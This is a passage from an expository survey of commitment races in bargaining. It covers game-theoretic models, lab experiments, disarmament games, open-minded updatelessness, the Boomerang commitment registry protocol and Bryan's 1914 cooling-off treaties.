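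Dutta considers only equilibria in which nobody randomises. In these, the players foresee how a clash would end and never have one. Their demands add up to exactly 100, and player 1's share lies between

100*k*₁ / (1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂) and 100(1 + *k*₁) / (1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂).

When both penalties are 1, this range runs from about 33 to 67. With absolute commitments, any division from 100–0 to 0–100 could be an equilibrium.

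More unequal divisions fail because a large demand by one player makes the other firmer. If player 2 expects player 1 to demand 80, player 2 could ask for the remaining 20 but does better by demanding 50.

1. The demands now exceed the pie by 30.
2. If player 2 backed down, it would get 20 and pay 30. It prefers a deadlock, so it will stick.
3. If player 1 backs down, it gets 50 and pays 30, which leaves 20. It prefers this to nothing, so it backs down.
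4. Player 2 gets 50 instead of 20.

This doesn't work against a demand of 65. Player 2 would have to demand more than 70 to make itself firm, and at that level player 1 would also be worse off backing down than holding firm.

### The race to be firm

A penalty for backing down raises the share of the player who faces it. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) had already shown this in a model where the Nash solution, applied to the payoffs after penalties, determines the outcome when demands clash. Under certain assumptions about the penalties, that model has only one equilibrium, and a player's share in it always rises with its own marginal cost of backing down. With the penalties used here, player 1's share is 100(1 + *k*₁)/(2 + *k*₁ + *k*₂).

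| Penalty per point (player 1, player 2) | Player 1's share, Dutta's model | Player 1's share, Muthoo's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 33 to 67 | 50 |
| 3, 1 | 60 to 80 | 67 |
| 3, 3 | 43 to 57 | 50 |
| 9, 3 | 69 to 77 | 71 |
| 9, 9 | 47 to 53 | 50 |

Each player therefore wants a higher penalty than the other, and they compete to raise their penalties instead of racing to make demands. Suppose each player can raise its penalty from 1 to 3 by spending 5 points on a campaign that rouses its own voters. In Muthoo's model, the higher penalty raises a player's share by about 17 points whatever the other does, from 50 to 67 if the other hasn't raised its penalty and from 33 to 50 if it has. So both run campaigns, and each ends up with 45 points instead of 50.

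The wasted 5 points may be a smaller problem than losing the ability to back down after a mistake. If two players with penalties of 1 both demand 60 by mistake, either can still back down and keep 20. With penalties of 3, a player who backed down would get 40 but lose 60, so both hold to their demands and get nothing. Any penalty above 2 has this effect. Such mistakes don't happen in the two models, because the players know each other's penalties and predict each other perfectly. Real bargainers can make them, and those who have competed to commit more firmly will have lost the ability to back down that made their commitments safe.

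As both penalties grow without limit, the commitments become absolute, and the range of divisions in Dutta's model shrinks to a single one that depends only on the ratio of the penalties. A player whose penalty is twice the other's gets two thirds of the pie. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* extends the idea to bargaining over many rounds. The players agree immediately if they are familiar with each other, meaning that they would never follow a plan both would want to renegotiate. In other equilibria, agreement is delayed and demands change gradually.

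In international politics, the penalty for backing down is often what a leader would lose at home. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu, 2009) models leaders who have no private information to signal and make public commitments only for leverage. When both sides do this, war becomes an equilibrium outcome.

### How firm people choose to be

The race argument implies that people who can choose their own penalty will choose a high one. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, tested this with a modified Ultimatum Game. Before receiving an offer, the responder announced a minimum acceptable offer and chose a penalty for accepting less. For example, a responder who announces a minimum of 50 out of 100 with a penalty of 30 will still accept 40, since that leaves them 10. With a penalty of 50, they would lose by accepting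 any offer below their minimum.

Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in to those who did. When Chen and colleagues told responders the least that the proposer would accept, the results suggested that responders weren't choosing lower penalties to leave room for agreement. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to choose partial commitments.

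People also hold back when their commitments are irrevocable. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena bargain over €12 for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. Without a deal, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to refusing anything below a stated amount. A purely self-interested responder would demand €10, but no one did, and the average demand was about €6.40. When both sides could commit at the same time, responders' commitments clustered even more tightly around an even split, and high demands became rarer. In the late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal in both versions, whereas responders still rejected many offers in the ordinary Ultimatum Game.

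Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities explain this restraint. Shared ideas of fairness also limited the effect of commitments in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016), an experiment where two different divisions each had some claim to be the obvious one. Being able to make a binding commitment helped whoever had that ability, but most settlements stayed between the two divisions. People may therefore be slower to commit than the models imply, at least when the stakes are a few euros, though an agent without these concerns about fairness would have no reason to hold back.

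### Commitments that may not hold

In the models so far, both sides know how costly backing down would be. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, assumed instead that players learn their own cost only after making their demands and never learn the other's. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reproduces the main results in a slightly simpler model. With probability *q*, a player's cost of backing down is larger than the whole pie, so the player is stuck. Otherwise backing down is free. The two costs are independent, so both players are stuck with probability *q*².

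Suppose *q* is 20% and the players are about to split the pie evenly. If one of them raises its demand to 60, there are four possibilities:

- Only the greedy player is stuck (16%). It gets 60.
- Only the other player is stuck (16%). The greedy player backs down and gets 50.
- Neither is stuck (64%). Both back down, and the greedy player gets 55.
- Both are stuck (4%), and they get nothing.

The greedy player averages 52.8, more than the 50 from an even split, so the even split is not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, both players demand 60. Because their commitments are uncertain, they again deadlock in one meeting out of 25 and average 48 each, the same as the players in the first section who each locked in 60 with probability 1/5.

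Dutta proves that whenever *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock, because a player who asks for a little more is likelier to get it than to end up in deadlock. When *q* is higher, a peaceful equilibrium is no longer ruled out, but much worse ones also exist. If *q* is 80%, both players may demand 90 and deadlock 64% of the time, averaging 18 each. Neither gains by giving way in advance, because that would secure only the 10 that the other's demand leaves.

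Dutta contrasts this with a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which a commitment attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q*, however much the player demands. Both sides try to commit to the entire pie, and again they deadlock with probability *q*². Suppose that a side whose commitment holds gets everything from a side that isn't bound, and that two unbound sides split the pie evenly. Trying to commit then raises a side's expected share by 50*q* percentage points if the other side doesn't try, and by 50*q*(1 − *q*) if it does. When *q* is one half, these gains are 25 and 12.5 points, so a side should try in either case unless trying costs more than it gains.

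The second gain disappears when commitments never fail. A side certain to face a binding commitment gains nothing by making its own, so even a tiny cost of committing is enough to deter it. Perfectly reliable commitments therefore allow two peaceful outcomes, in which one side commits and the other gives way, as well as one with a high risk of conflict. A small chance of failure removes the peaceful outcomes, because each side then commits in the hope that its own commitment will hold and the other's will fail.

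| Chance that a commitment holds | Chance of deadlock | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 49.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90% | 81% | 9.5 |

Very unreliable commitments do little damage, so both sides would be better off if these were the only kind either could make. But each side would prefer a more reliable commitment for itself. If both sides' commitments are 10% reliable and one side improves to 90%, its average rises from 49.5 to 85.5, and the other's falls to 5.5. The other side can then raise its average to 9.5 by improving to 90% as well. This is the same race to be firm that occurs with penalties, except that the sides compete on reliability.

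Commitments may also lapse over time. In a later model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, this happens at random, after which the negotiator can make a new commitment. Both sides begin with incompatible commitments and reach agreement when one of them lapses, so the incompatibility only delays agreement. If each side's commitment has a 20% chance of lapsing in any month, the first lapse takes a little under three months on average. If the chance is 50%, it takes about 40 days. The terms are also more equal when commitments lapse faster, presumably because a side that can wait for the other's commitment to lapse won't accept a very small share. More patient negotiators, and those with longer-lasting commitments, get more on average, so negotiators still have a reason to prefer durable commitments.

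### When greed makes a commitment fail

In these uncertain models, a greedy demand is as likely to hold as a modest one. Dutta shows that deadlock can disappear when the two are not equally likely to hold. Suppose that both players face the same cost of backing down, which may be anything from zero to more than the whole pie, and that both learn it almost exactly after their demands clash. If one has demanded 80 of a pie of 100 and the other 60, backing down gives the first player 40 minus the cost and the second 20 minus the cost.

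If the cost is 30, backing down is worthwhile for the first, greedier player but not for the second, so the greedier player gives way. If the cost is below 20, either could give way, but Dutta shows that slight uncertainty about the exact cost leads both to expect the greedier player to do so. Only a cost above 40 produces a deadlock. Because the greedier player otherwise gives way, each wants to be the less greedy one, and they undercut each other until their demands are compatible.

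This result depends on details that bargainers may not control. If the costs of revoking a commitment can only be zero or prohibitive, both players may demand the whole pie even when they know they will face the same cost. If the costs are independent, Dutta's proof that there is no deadlock requires high costs to be common enough.

Dutta argues that political disputes often reveal the costs of retreating before anyone has to retreat. When the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill, nobody knew which side the public would favour. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had enormous support and much more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

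### Giving up options in small steps

An agent can also commit gradually, and it can commit to giving up weapons instead of making concessions. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) study two players who take turns permanently giving up options. Either player can stop the process at any turn, and the two then play the game with the remaining options. The players could be two countries with missiles, or two companies with patents they could use to damage each other.

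In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, suppose A gives up defecting altogether. B then has no reason to do the same, because defecting earns it 4 instead of 3. A foresees this, so it never gives up defecting.

One remedy is to keep an option that hurts both sides. Deng and Conitzer add a "painful" option that gives both players 0.5 when one uses it and the other defects. If A gives up defecting but keeps this option, A will use it if B defects, so B would get only 0.5 by defecting. B therefore gives up defecting too. Both players then prefer cooperating to using the painful option, and each gets 3.

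The other remedy is gradual disarmament, in which each player lowers a cap on the probability with which it can defect. Both always defect as often as their caps allow, so a player with cap *p* facing an opponent with cap *q* gets an average payoff of 3 + *p* − 3*q*. A player that lowers its cap by 10 percentage points reduces its own average payoff by 0.1 and raises its opponent's by 0.3. The table shows what happens when the players take turns halving their caps.

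| Last step | A's cap | B's cap | A's payoff if they stop here | B's payoff if they stop here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| A halves | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B halves | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| A halves | 25% | 50% | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| B halves | 25% | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If B betrays A after the first step, A loses 0.5, compared with 1 if it had disarmed all at once. By A's second step, it can lose at most 0.25. B also has little reason to betray A, because it would get 2.5 or 2.75 by stopping, while both players approach 3 if they continue. Stopping earns B more than 3 only when A's cap is less than a third of B's, so the steps are safe as long as neither player cuts too much at once.

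The process must not have a known last step. The player due to take that step would refuse, because lowering its own cap would only leave it worse off. The step before would then be the last, and the player due to take it would refuse for the same reason, and so on back to the first step. Deng and Conitzer solve this by using a weighted coin toss after each step to decide whether the process ends. Halving works if the chance of ending after each step is at most one third, and the smaller this chance is, the closer the players' average gets to 3.

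Deng and Conitzer suggest enforcing a cap on a probability by tying the option to something random, such as the weather. If it is cloudy 30% of the time, a player that has made itself unable to attack under cloud can attack at most 70% of the time. The cap can also stand for a quantity, such as the share of its resources that a country can devote to attack. In a follow-up, *Disarmament Games with Resource*, players give up resources instead of options. The paper includes a similar result for resources that players can give up a fraction at a time.

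Deng and Conitzer prove that, with gradual steps, players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could have guaranteed itself at the start. Players can come close to these payoffs in a reasonable number of steps, and an efficient procedure finds the steps. When players can only give up whole options, deciding whether a given outcome is reachable is NP-complete. Like the folk theorem for program games, the result for gradual steps covers lopsided outcomes as well as fair ones, so the players must still agree on which outcome to aim for.

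The proof also relies on a threat. If a player departs from the plan, the other stops the process and does whatever hurts that player most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means defecting, which the punisher would want to do anyway. In Chicken, however, a driver can give up the option of swerving, and doing so on the first turn is in effect throwing out the steering wheel. The punishment is then a crash, in which the punisher loses 100 instead of the 1 lost by swerving. A driver who doubts that the other will carry out the threat therefore has a strong reason to give up swerving first.

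## Committing to deliberate before choosing a demand

A weak commitment limits the damage from a badly chosen demand. An agent might instead try to choose a better demand by committing to a procedure. Before fixing any demand, it commits to reason for some time, or to make whatever demand it would have chosen with a better understanding.

Committing to deliberate differs from having no commitment and from delaying a commitment already made. Suppose three buyers are each bargaining over a pie of 100, and on day ten each sees the seller lock in a demand of 60. The first buyer has committed to nothing and takes the remaining 40. The second signed a demand of 60 on day one, but an enforced delay keeps it from becoming binding until day thirty, and the buyer can only confirm or withdraw it. The third has bound itself to study the matter for thirty days and then demand whatever its method recommends.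 It has no demand yet, and its method determines whether the seller's move affects what it will demand.

*The Commitment Races problem* compares the temptation to skip this deliberation to the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop, and the pot grows while they continue, but each does better by stopping just before the other would. Similarly, agents benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing earlier. Kokotajlo once tried to commit too early, resolving to be updateless from then on after first hearing of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution couldn't bind.

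### How long to think

How long to deliberate is a strategic choice. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) describes a model by Larson and Sandholm in which agents have limited computing power and a deadline. Each agent decides how much computation to spend on its own problem, its opponent's problem or a joint one. At the deadline, the agents either use their own solutions or bargain over a joint solution. In what Larson and Sandholm call a deliberation equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing its strategy, including how it computes.

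Deliberation also takes time. In the pie game, players who each lock in 60 one time in five average 48. Suppose deliberation would reliably lead both to an even split, but delay shrinks the pie by 10% a month. Deliberating for a month then leaves each with 45, which is less than the 48 they would average by taking the risk. Deliberating for a week leaves each with about 48.8, which is slightly more.

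*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes an agent that first reasons briefly with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them the longer it runs. The agent then chooses a policy for using the results of longer reasoning. For example, a bargainer might decide after an hour that later calculations may change its estimate of what the pie is worth but not its response to a locked demand. The drawback is that the agent chooses its policy after only the brief reasoning, when it is less informed. The post also expresses doubt that the method offers the insight a real solution would.

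### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent plans from its prior, the probabilities it started with before seeing any evidence. But the prior may leave out some possibilities. Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan when it discovers such a possibility. A closed-minded agent may be unable to carry out its plan, since it could discover a rule that forbids the planned action. An open-minded agent works out what its prior should have been, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best according to this revised prior.

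In this version of Chicken, Alice gets 0 if she dares and her opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. The opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly.

1. Alice believes that every opponent will predict her policy and choose the best reply. If her policy is always to dare, the opponent swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the opponent dares, the opponent dares and she gets −1. She therefore plans always to dare.
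2. Her opponent dares. Her model ruled this out, and it now occurs to her that some drivers may dare whatever her policy is. These include drivers who dare by mistake.
3. She asks what share of such drivers she should have expected at the start, if she had thought of them. She doesn't count the fact that this driver has just dared.
4. She recalculates. If the share is 20%, always daring would have averaged −2, so she swerves and gets −1. If the share is 5%, always daring would have averaged −0.5, so she keeps going.

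Step 3 keeps the other side's demand from weakening Alice's policy. A driver who just reacted to the dare would always swerve. Alice swerves only if she thinks she should have expected more than one driver in ten to be bound to dare. The drawback is that when the share of such drivers is 5%, she drives into a crash she can see coming, because the same policy makes ordinary opponents swerve.

Macé and colleagues think that in more realistic cases the overlooked possibility might be a principle of fairness. For example, an AI might commit to refusing any offer of less than half a pie without having considered that others could want to equalise gains in welfare instead of shares.

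### Manipulation through awareness

As the first section described, an ordinary driver can exploit Alice by daring on purpose to make her think of drivers who are bound to dare. If she settles on 20%, she swerves and gets −1 against someone who would otherwise have given way.

Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that revises its policy only if doing so would not make it exploitable in this way. In Alice's game, this agent always dares, just like a closed-minded one, and averages −2 if the share really is 20%. They prefer the open-minded policy because an agent that trusts its revised prior would have wanted that policy from the start. If Alice had known about bound drivers all along, she would have planned to swerve, and ordinary drivers would have taken advantage of that too. On this view, if others can gain by making her aware of something, it is something she would have wanted to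 consider anyway.

Alice's reply is only as good as her revised prior. If the true share of bound drivers is 2%, always daring averages −0.2, so an opponent who gets her to believe the share is 20% lowers her average payoff by 0.8 per meeting. How easy this is depends on how she sets her prior. The principle of indifference gives every possibility the same probability, so a single dare would raise her estimate from zero to one half, and describing a second kind of bound driver would then raise it to two thirds. Macé and colleagues use this principle only as an unrealistic illustration. Another popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the old probabilities but doesn't restrict how much weight the new possibility gets. It would be safer to study the processes that produce opponents, such as evolution, because a vivid description of a stubborn driver isn't evidence that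 such drivers are common.

Opponents can also be selective. A rival might mention stubborn drivers but not the people who imitate them.

An opponent can also influence Alice without lying. It can really commit to an outlandish demand, chosen because Alice has never thought of it, and rely on her to take the possibility seriously once she sees it. If many agents try this, they are racing again, this time to shape one another's priors. Alice could respond by counting only commitments made independently of her policy, which would exclude those that drivers make in order to influence her. But she would then have to tell the two kinds apart, and it is hard to detect when a driver is only pretending to have committed independently.

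Even an agent that is now open-minded may want to stop being so. Macé and colleagues think this would require at least one of three conditions: staying open-minded takes more computation, it could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse, or others respond better to a closed-minded agent. Others might respond better because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and is therefore a more effective commitment. In that case, agents again gain by cutting their deliberation short.

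### Which prior to trust

In *Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory), Demski (2025) gives another reason not to plan forever from one's first prior. Suppose an AI knows that people want either rainbows, worth 100, or puppies, worth 90. It considers both equally likely and will soon find out which is true. Suppose also that people care as much about what the AI does in the case that turns out not to be real as in the real one. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 on average, because there is a half chance that people want rainbows and value them at 100 in each of the two cases. Making whichever people want is worth only 95. An updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies.

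Demski had already defended open-minded updatelessness in 2024, partly because an agent may be unsure which prior is correct, but that essay contained no concrete proposal. The 2025 essay treats the competing hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they reach no deal, the agent acts as an ordinary agent that updates on evidence would. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution. No hypothesis ends up worse off than under ordinary updating, so the AI can't ignore the people who want puppies.

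This protects values that the AI has yet to learn, but it would be a poor way to bargain. In Alice's game, the fallback is to swerve whenever the opponent dares, which gives her −1 against everyone. No policy does better against drivers who are bound to dare, and any policy that sometimes dares does worse against them. The hypothesis that her opponent is bound to dare would therefore rule out daring, even if Alice thought only one driver in a million was like this. She would be as exploitable as a driver who always yields. Demski acknowledges that two hypotheses with exactly opposite preferences can similarly block every improvement on the fallback. One suggested remedy is to satisfy only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, but someone then has to decide which ones to leave out.

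A more general doubt applies to every scheme of this kind, because an agent can either let a piece of information change its policy or keep the bargaining power that comes from ignoring it. Learning that 20% of drivers are bound to dare helps Alice avoid crashes, but if ordinary drivers foresee that she will learn this, they have a reason to dare too. She can treat some kinds of information differently from others. For example, working out what a deal is worth to her seems fairly safe, while studying how opponents commit seems less so. But to know which thoughts are dangerous, she would already have to understand her opponents, and she is deliberating partly to learn about them.

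### Deliberating without looking

A simpler safeguard is to deliberate without looking at the other side's demand. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves*, tested whether not looking helps. Pairs of players divided 100 points by naming demands, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. Before the first player named a demand, the second irrevocably chose whether to see it. The first player knew about this choice in one version of the game but not in another.

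| Second player's choice | Did the first player know? | First player's average demand | Second player's average earnings | Points earned by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't look | Yes | 49.6 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| Looked | Yes | 63.3 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| Didn't look | No | 59.9 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| Looked | No | 59.9 | 33.7 | 80.3 |

Refusing to look gained the second player about 15 points when the first player knew about it, and lost the second player about 12 when the first player didn't. People took time to see the advantage. When the first player could see the choice, fewer than 40% of second players refused to look in the first round, but more than 85% did by the end of the 15 rounds.

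Poulsen and Roos note that moving second without seeing the first move is strategically the same as moving at the same time. The players avoided clashes because an even split was the obvious choice. When the second player had visibly refused to look, about nine in ten demands were for exactly 50. Two AIs that disagree about what is fair would have no such obvious split to choose.

If two deliberators both refuse to look at each other's choices, they are again playing simultaneous Chicken. Deliberation may still help them. In the first section's version of the game, where each driver loses 100 in a crash, it might lead both to the equilibrium in which they randomise, each daring about 5% of the time and crashing about once in 430 meetings. But deliberation doesn't guarantee this. Two careful drivers could study the same traffic records, correctly conclude that 97% of drivers swerve, and crash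 because each dared in the expectation that the other would swerve.

It is also hard to say what counts as looking. Suppose an agent reads the other side's program and, after a week of thought, deduces that the program will demand 60. The agent now knows as much as if it had observed the demand. Macé and colleagues leave open how an updateless agent should treat such conclusions, which come from logic and not from new observations. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, real agents must decide how long to think about what various programs will do before they commit. A blindfolded agent can therefore still lose bargaining power by thinking too much about its opponent.

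### Meeting a fast committer

A deliberator is most vulnerable to an opponent that commits before the deliberation ends. Suppose the two would split a pie of 100 evenly if neither locked in a demand. Strategic opponents lock in a demand for 60 during the deliberation if they expect to average more than 50 by doing so. Other opponents have independently committed to 60. The table shows the deliberator's average share under three ways of responding to demands that opponents lock in while it deliberates. The refusal rate comes from the earlier rule for unfair demands, under which the deliberator accepts a demand for 60 just under five times in six.

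| Response to demands made meanwhile | Against strategic opponents | Against independent commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 40 | 40 |
| Refuses one in six, and others can verify this | 50 | 33 |
| Refuses one in six, but others expect it to accept | 33 | 33 |

Verifiable refusal is better than acceptance when fewer than 60% of opponents have committed independently. Refusal that nobody believes is worse than either, because the deliberator suffers the conflicts without deterring anyone.

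A self-interested agent might still prefer not to deliberate. If it locks in 60 immediately and strategic opponents adapt, it gets 60 from them and nothing from opponents who committed independently. This beats deliberating with verifiable refusal when fewer than 3 in 13 opponents (about 23%) committed independently. If the strategic opponents are deliberators who verifiably refuse, locking in 60 averages just under 50 and the advantage disappears, so deliberation is easier to sustain once it is common than to start.

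Others also need to verify that the deliberation is real. An agent could settle on 60 on day one, spend a month pretending to think, and present the demand as its considered judgement. It could also keep extending the deliberation until the other side gives in. A published program with a fixed running time would prevent both, but a faster opponent could run the program and learn the result before the deliberator does. If the program will accept a demand for 60, the opponent then commits to demanding 60. An opponent that lacks the resources to run the program has to guess the result.

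The agent can make this easier by publishing its refusal rule separately from the rest of its reasoning. Opponents can then check how it will treat early demands without simulating a month of thought. But a refusal rule needs a fairness standard, which the agent may have hoped to reconsider during that month. One solution is to make the rule depend on the eventual result. The agent accepts an early demand with a probability just low enough that the opponent gets, on average, slightly less than the share the deliberation finds fair. If an opponent thinks the agent is equally likely to conclude that the opponent deserves 45 or 55, locking in a demand for 60 still yields just under 50 on average, so the opponent gains nothing by hurrying.

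Agents can still compete over the choice of procedure. A buyer who promises to follow the advice of an appraiser known for low valuations has in effect already committed to a low price, however long the appraiser takes.

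## Waiting periods before a commitment binds or is carried out

A waiting period is a fixed time, such as thirty days, that must pass before a commitment binds or before an agent may carry out a threatened action. Outsiders need only a clock or a calendar to check that the time has passed, so an agent can't fake the wait as it could fake deliberation.

These two delays have different effects. Suppose a union demands a 10% raise. If the demand becomes binding only after a month, the union can still drop it if it learns that the employer has locked in an offer of 5%. If the demand binds at once but the union may not strike for 80 days, the two sides' demands still clash, and the delay only gives them time to settle before a strike does any damage.

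### The Boomerang protocol

*Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* (2023) puts the delay before a commitment binds. It assumes a shared registry for commitments, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body. The registry must establish when each agent published its commitment, and committing there must be cheaper or more credible than committing elsewhere. It has three basic rules:

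1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed time, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before that time runs out, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment and submits this decision in sealed form, using a hash like the one proposed for the dice. It reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early gains the power to cancel the commitment.
3. A decision may depend on what another agent decides only if the other agent's commitment binds earlier.

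The post illustrates the rules with its own version of Chicken. A crash is worth −100 to each driver, daring against a driver who swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20 because it takes the car through a shrubbery. Commitments stay tentative for one minute, and the drivers have three minutes before they would crash.

- At 0:01, Alice registers a commitment to dare, which will bind at 1:01.
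- At 0:02, Bob registers the same commitment because he hasn't yet seen hers. His will bind at 1:02.
- At 0:53, Bob seals his decision, which is to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment.
- At 0:55, Alice seals her decision to keep it.
- By 1:07, both have revealed their decisions. Alice is now bound to dare and Bob is free to swerve.

Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20, whereas without the delay both would have got −100. Bob's conditional decision can't hurt him, because he gets −20 instead of −100 if Alice keeps her commitment, and he still dares and gets 10 if she withdraws. Alice can't make her decision depend on his, so she does best to keep her commitment unless she thinks the chance that Bob will dare regardless is more than 3/11 (about 27%).

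The secrecy in rule 2 prevents a new race. If Bob could prove to Alice at 0:40 that he had decided to dare no matter what, she would withdraw and he would get 10, so each driver would hurry to prove such a decision to the other first. Under rule 2, Alice could respond by cancelling Bob's commitment and keeping her own.

The outcome is the same as under the timestamp tie-break, where the side that committed later yields. According to the post, a clause like "if I came second, I swerve" might be enough in a game as simple as Chicken. But an agent can write that clause only if it knows in advance which commitments would clash with its own. A tentative period gives agents time to discover incompatible demands they didn't foresee, such as those of the two business partners who measured profits differently.

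### A fourth rule for better deals

The drivers chose their commitments in a hurry, so they may have missed a better option. At 0:37, Bob realises that they could both stop. He would publicly declare Alice the tougher driver and pay her 1, so she would get 11 instead of 10 and he would get −1 instead of −20. But Alice would have to give up her commitment first, and rule 3 doesn't let her make giving it up conditional on a promise that binds later than her commitment does.

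An optional fourth rule lets Bob allow Alice's decision to depend on his promise. He registers the promise with this permission at 0:37, and it becomes binding at 1:37. Alice seals a decision to withdraw if he keeps the promise. He keeps it, and both stop.

Alice may also refuse the permission to get a better offer. Stopping saves Bob 20 before he pays her anything, so he would gain from any payment below 20. If she turns down his offer of 1, he may offer 15. They are now bargaining over how to split 20 before a deadline, and if she refuses an offer too late for Bob to make another, they end up with 10 and −20 again. The post suggests setting a cutoff for offers some time before the deadline, so that both sides know which offer is the last.

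### Ways around the protocol

A commenter on the post objected that Alice would rather make a commitment she can't revoke. The reply was that she loses nothing under the protocol, since her commitment binds before Bob's does. Bob, however, has a reason to commit outside the registry. If he sees Alice's registration at 0:02, he has almost a minute to throw out a real steering wheel. Alice would then withdraw, and Bob would get 10 instead of −20. He couldn't do this if her commitment bound immediately, so the waiting period lets anyone who can commit outside the registry exploit her.

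A penalty for committing outside the registry will deter Bob only if it exceeds the 30 points he gains by doing so. The post calls imposing such a penalty the hardest part of the proposal. Members of the registry could penalise those who commit elsewhere, but each member would prefer to leave that burden to others. They would also find it easier to identify a forbidden contract on another blockchain than an agent that has committed by staking its reputation.

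Bob could also announce that he will dare no matter what, then pay a reliable proxy to seal and submit that decision for him. If the proxy tells nobody the secret number used in the seal, nobody can cancel the decision by proving what it is. Alice still believes the announcement because she trusts the proxy to do its job. The post lists this as an unsolved problem.

An agent can benefit from a reputation for ruthlessness without using a proxy. Suppose Bob dares even though Alice committed first, and they crash. His payoff is 80 lower than if he had swerved. If later opponents then give way to him even when they committed first, he gains 30 each time, so his gains exceed the loss after three meetings. Making all agents anonymous would prevent this but would also destroy reputations for honesty. Erasing only the identities of ruthless agents would backfire, because others would learn to fear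 anyone with a new identity.

Agents still race to register first, even if they all follow the rules. In the example, being first is worth 30 points, or 12 if the drivers reach the deal in which both stop. The protocol is meant to make speed irrelevant after registration. But an agent that seals its decision right away hints that it never considered withdrawing, so the post suggests a minimum time before anyone may seal a decision.

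### A right to withdraw is an option

Since agents can withdraw without penalty, they have little reason to be selective about what they register. An agent could register a demand for 90% in every negotiation it might enter and later drop any that proved inconvenient.

A similar problem arises in decentralised finance, which runs financial services as programs on blockchains. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (Engel, Herlihy and Xue, 2021) describes a swap of two digital currencies. Alice locks up her guilders, and Bob is then supposed to lock up his florins. The programs let each party either complete the swap or get its own coins back, so neither can rob the other. But Bob can watch the market before he acts, and if guilders lose value, he can walk away, leaving Alice's coins locked up until a timeout.

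In financial terms, Bob holds a free option. Suppose Alice's guilders are worth 100 florins and are equally likely to rise or fall by 4 before Bob must act. If they rise, he completes the swap and gains 4, and if they fall, he abandons it and loses nothing. He therefore gains 2 on average, at Alice's expense.

The remedy is to charge Bob a premium if he walks away. Engel and colleagues report that 2% is often appropriate, which in this example would cut his average gain to 1. Bob has to deposit the premium in advance, so Alice could walk away and leave it locked up. Bob may accept that risk because the deposit is much smaller than the sum it protects.

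A registry could also charge agents a fee for withdrawing. The fee would discourage frivolous demands, but like any penalty for backing down, it would make tentative commitments firmer. In the Boomerang example, a driver facing a certain crash would pay up to 80 to withdraw. If the fee were above 80, commitments would in effect bind as soon as drivers registered them, and two drivers who registered at the same moment would crash.

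Under European Union consumer law, people who buy goods online can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, while the seller remains bound. This deliberately one-sided rule protects buyers from their own haste and from sales pressure, but it also lets them keep looking for a better price after ordering.

### A year's wait before war

Waiting periods before a threatened action have a longer history. By late July 1914, the US secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, had concluded 21 treaties meant to delay wars. The *Treaty Between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914), signed that September, is typical. It required the two governments to refer a dispute to a five-member commission if diplomacy and existing agreements had failed to settle it. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one member from a third country, and the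 two governments chose the fifth member together. Neither could declare war or begin hostilities until the commission had reported, which it normally had to do within a year. After that, both were free to act as they liked.

Bryan (1914), in *Progress of the Peace Treaties*, explained that the treaties could cover every dispute only because they left governments this freedom. Arbitration binds both sides to accept the result, so governments had excluded disputes over their vital interests, independence and honour from earlier arbitration treaties. They could submit even these disputes to an investigation whose result did not bind them. Bryan hoped that the wait would allow "the subsidence of passion" and help to separate questions of fact from questions of honour.

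But countries can also use a year's wait to arm. Bryan's first five treaties, all with Central American states, therefore barred both sides from expanding their military programmes during an investigation unless a third power threatened them. He had thought governments might otherwise reject such a long delay. Most turned out to prefer treaties without the clause, and he dropped it.

Without such a freeze, a waiting period can make a war start sooner. Suppose two evenly matched countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Fighting now is worth 30 to each. If one country could use the year to raise its chance of winning to 80%, a later war would be worth 60 to it and nothing to its rival. A settlement that split the gains from avoiding that war equally would give the rival only 20, so the rival would do better by fighting now for 30.

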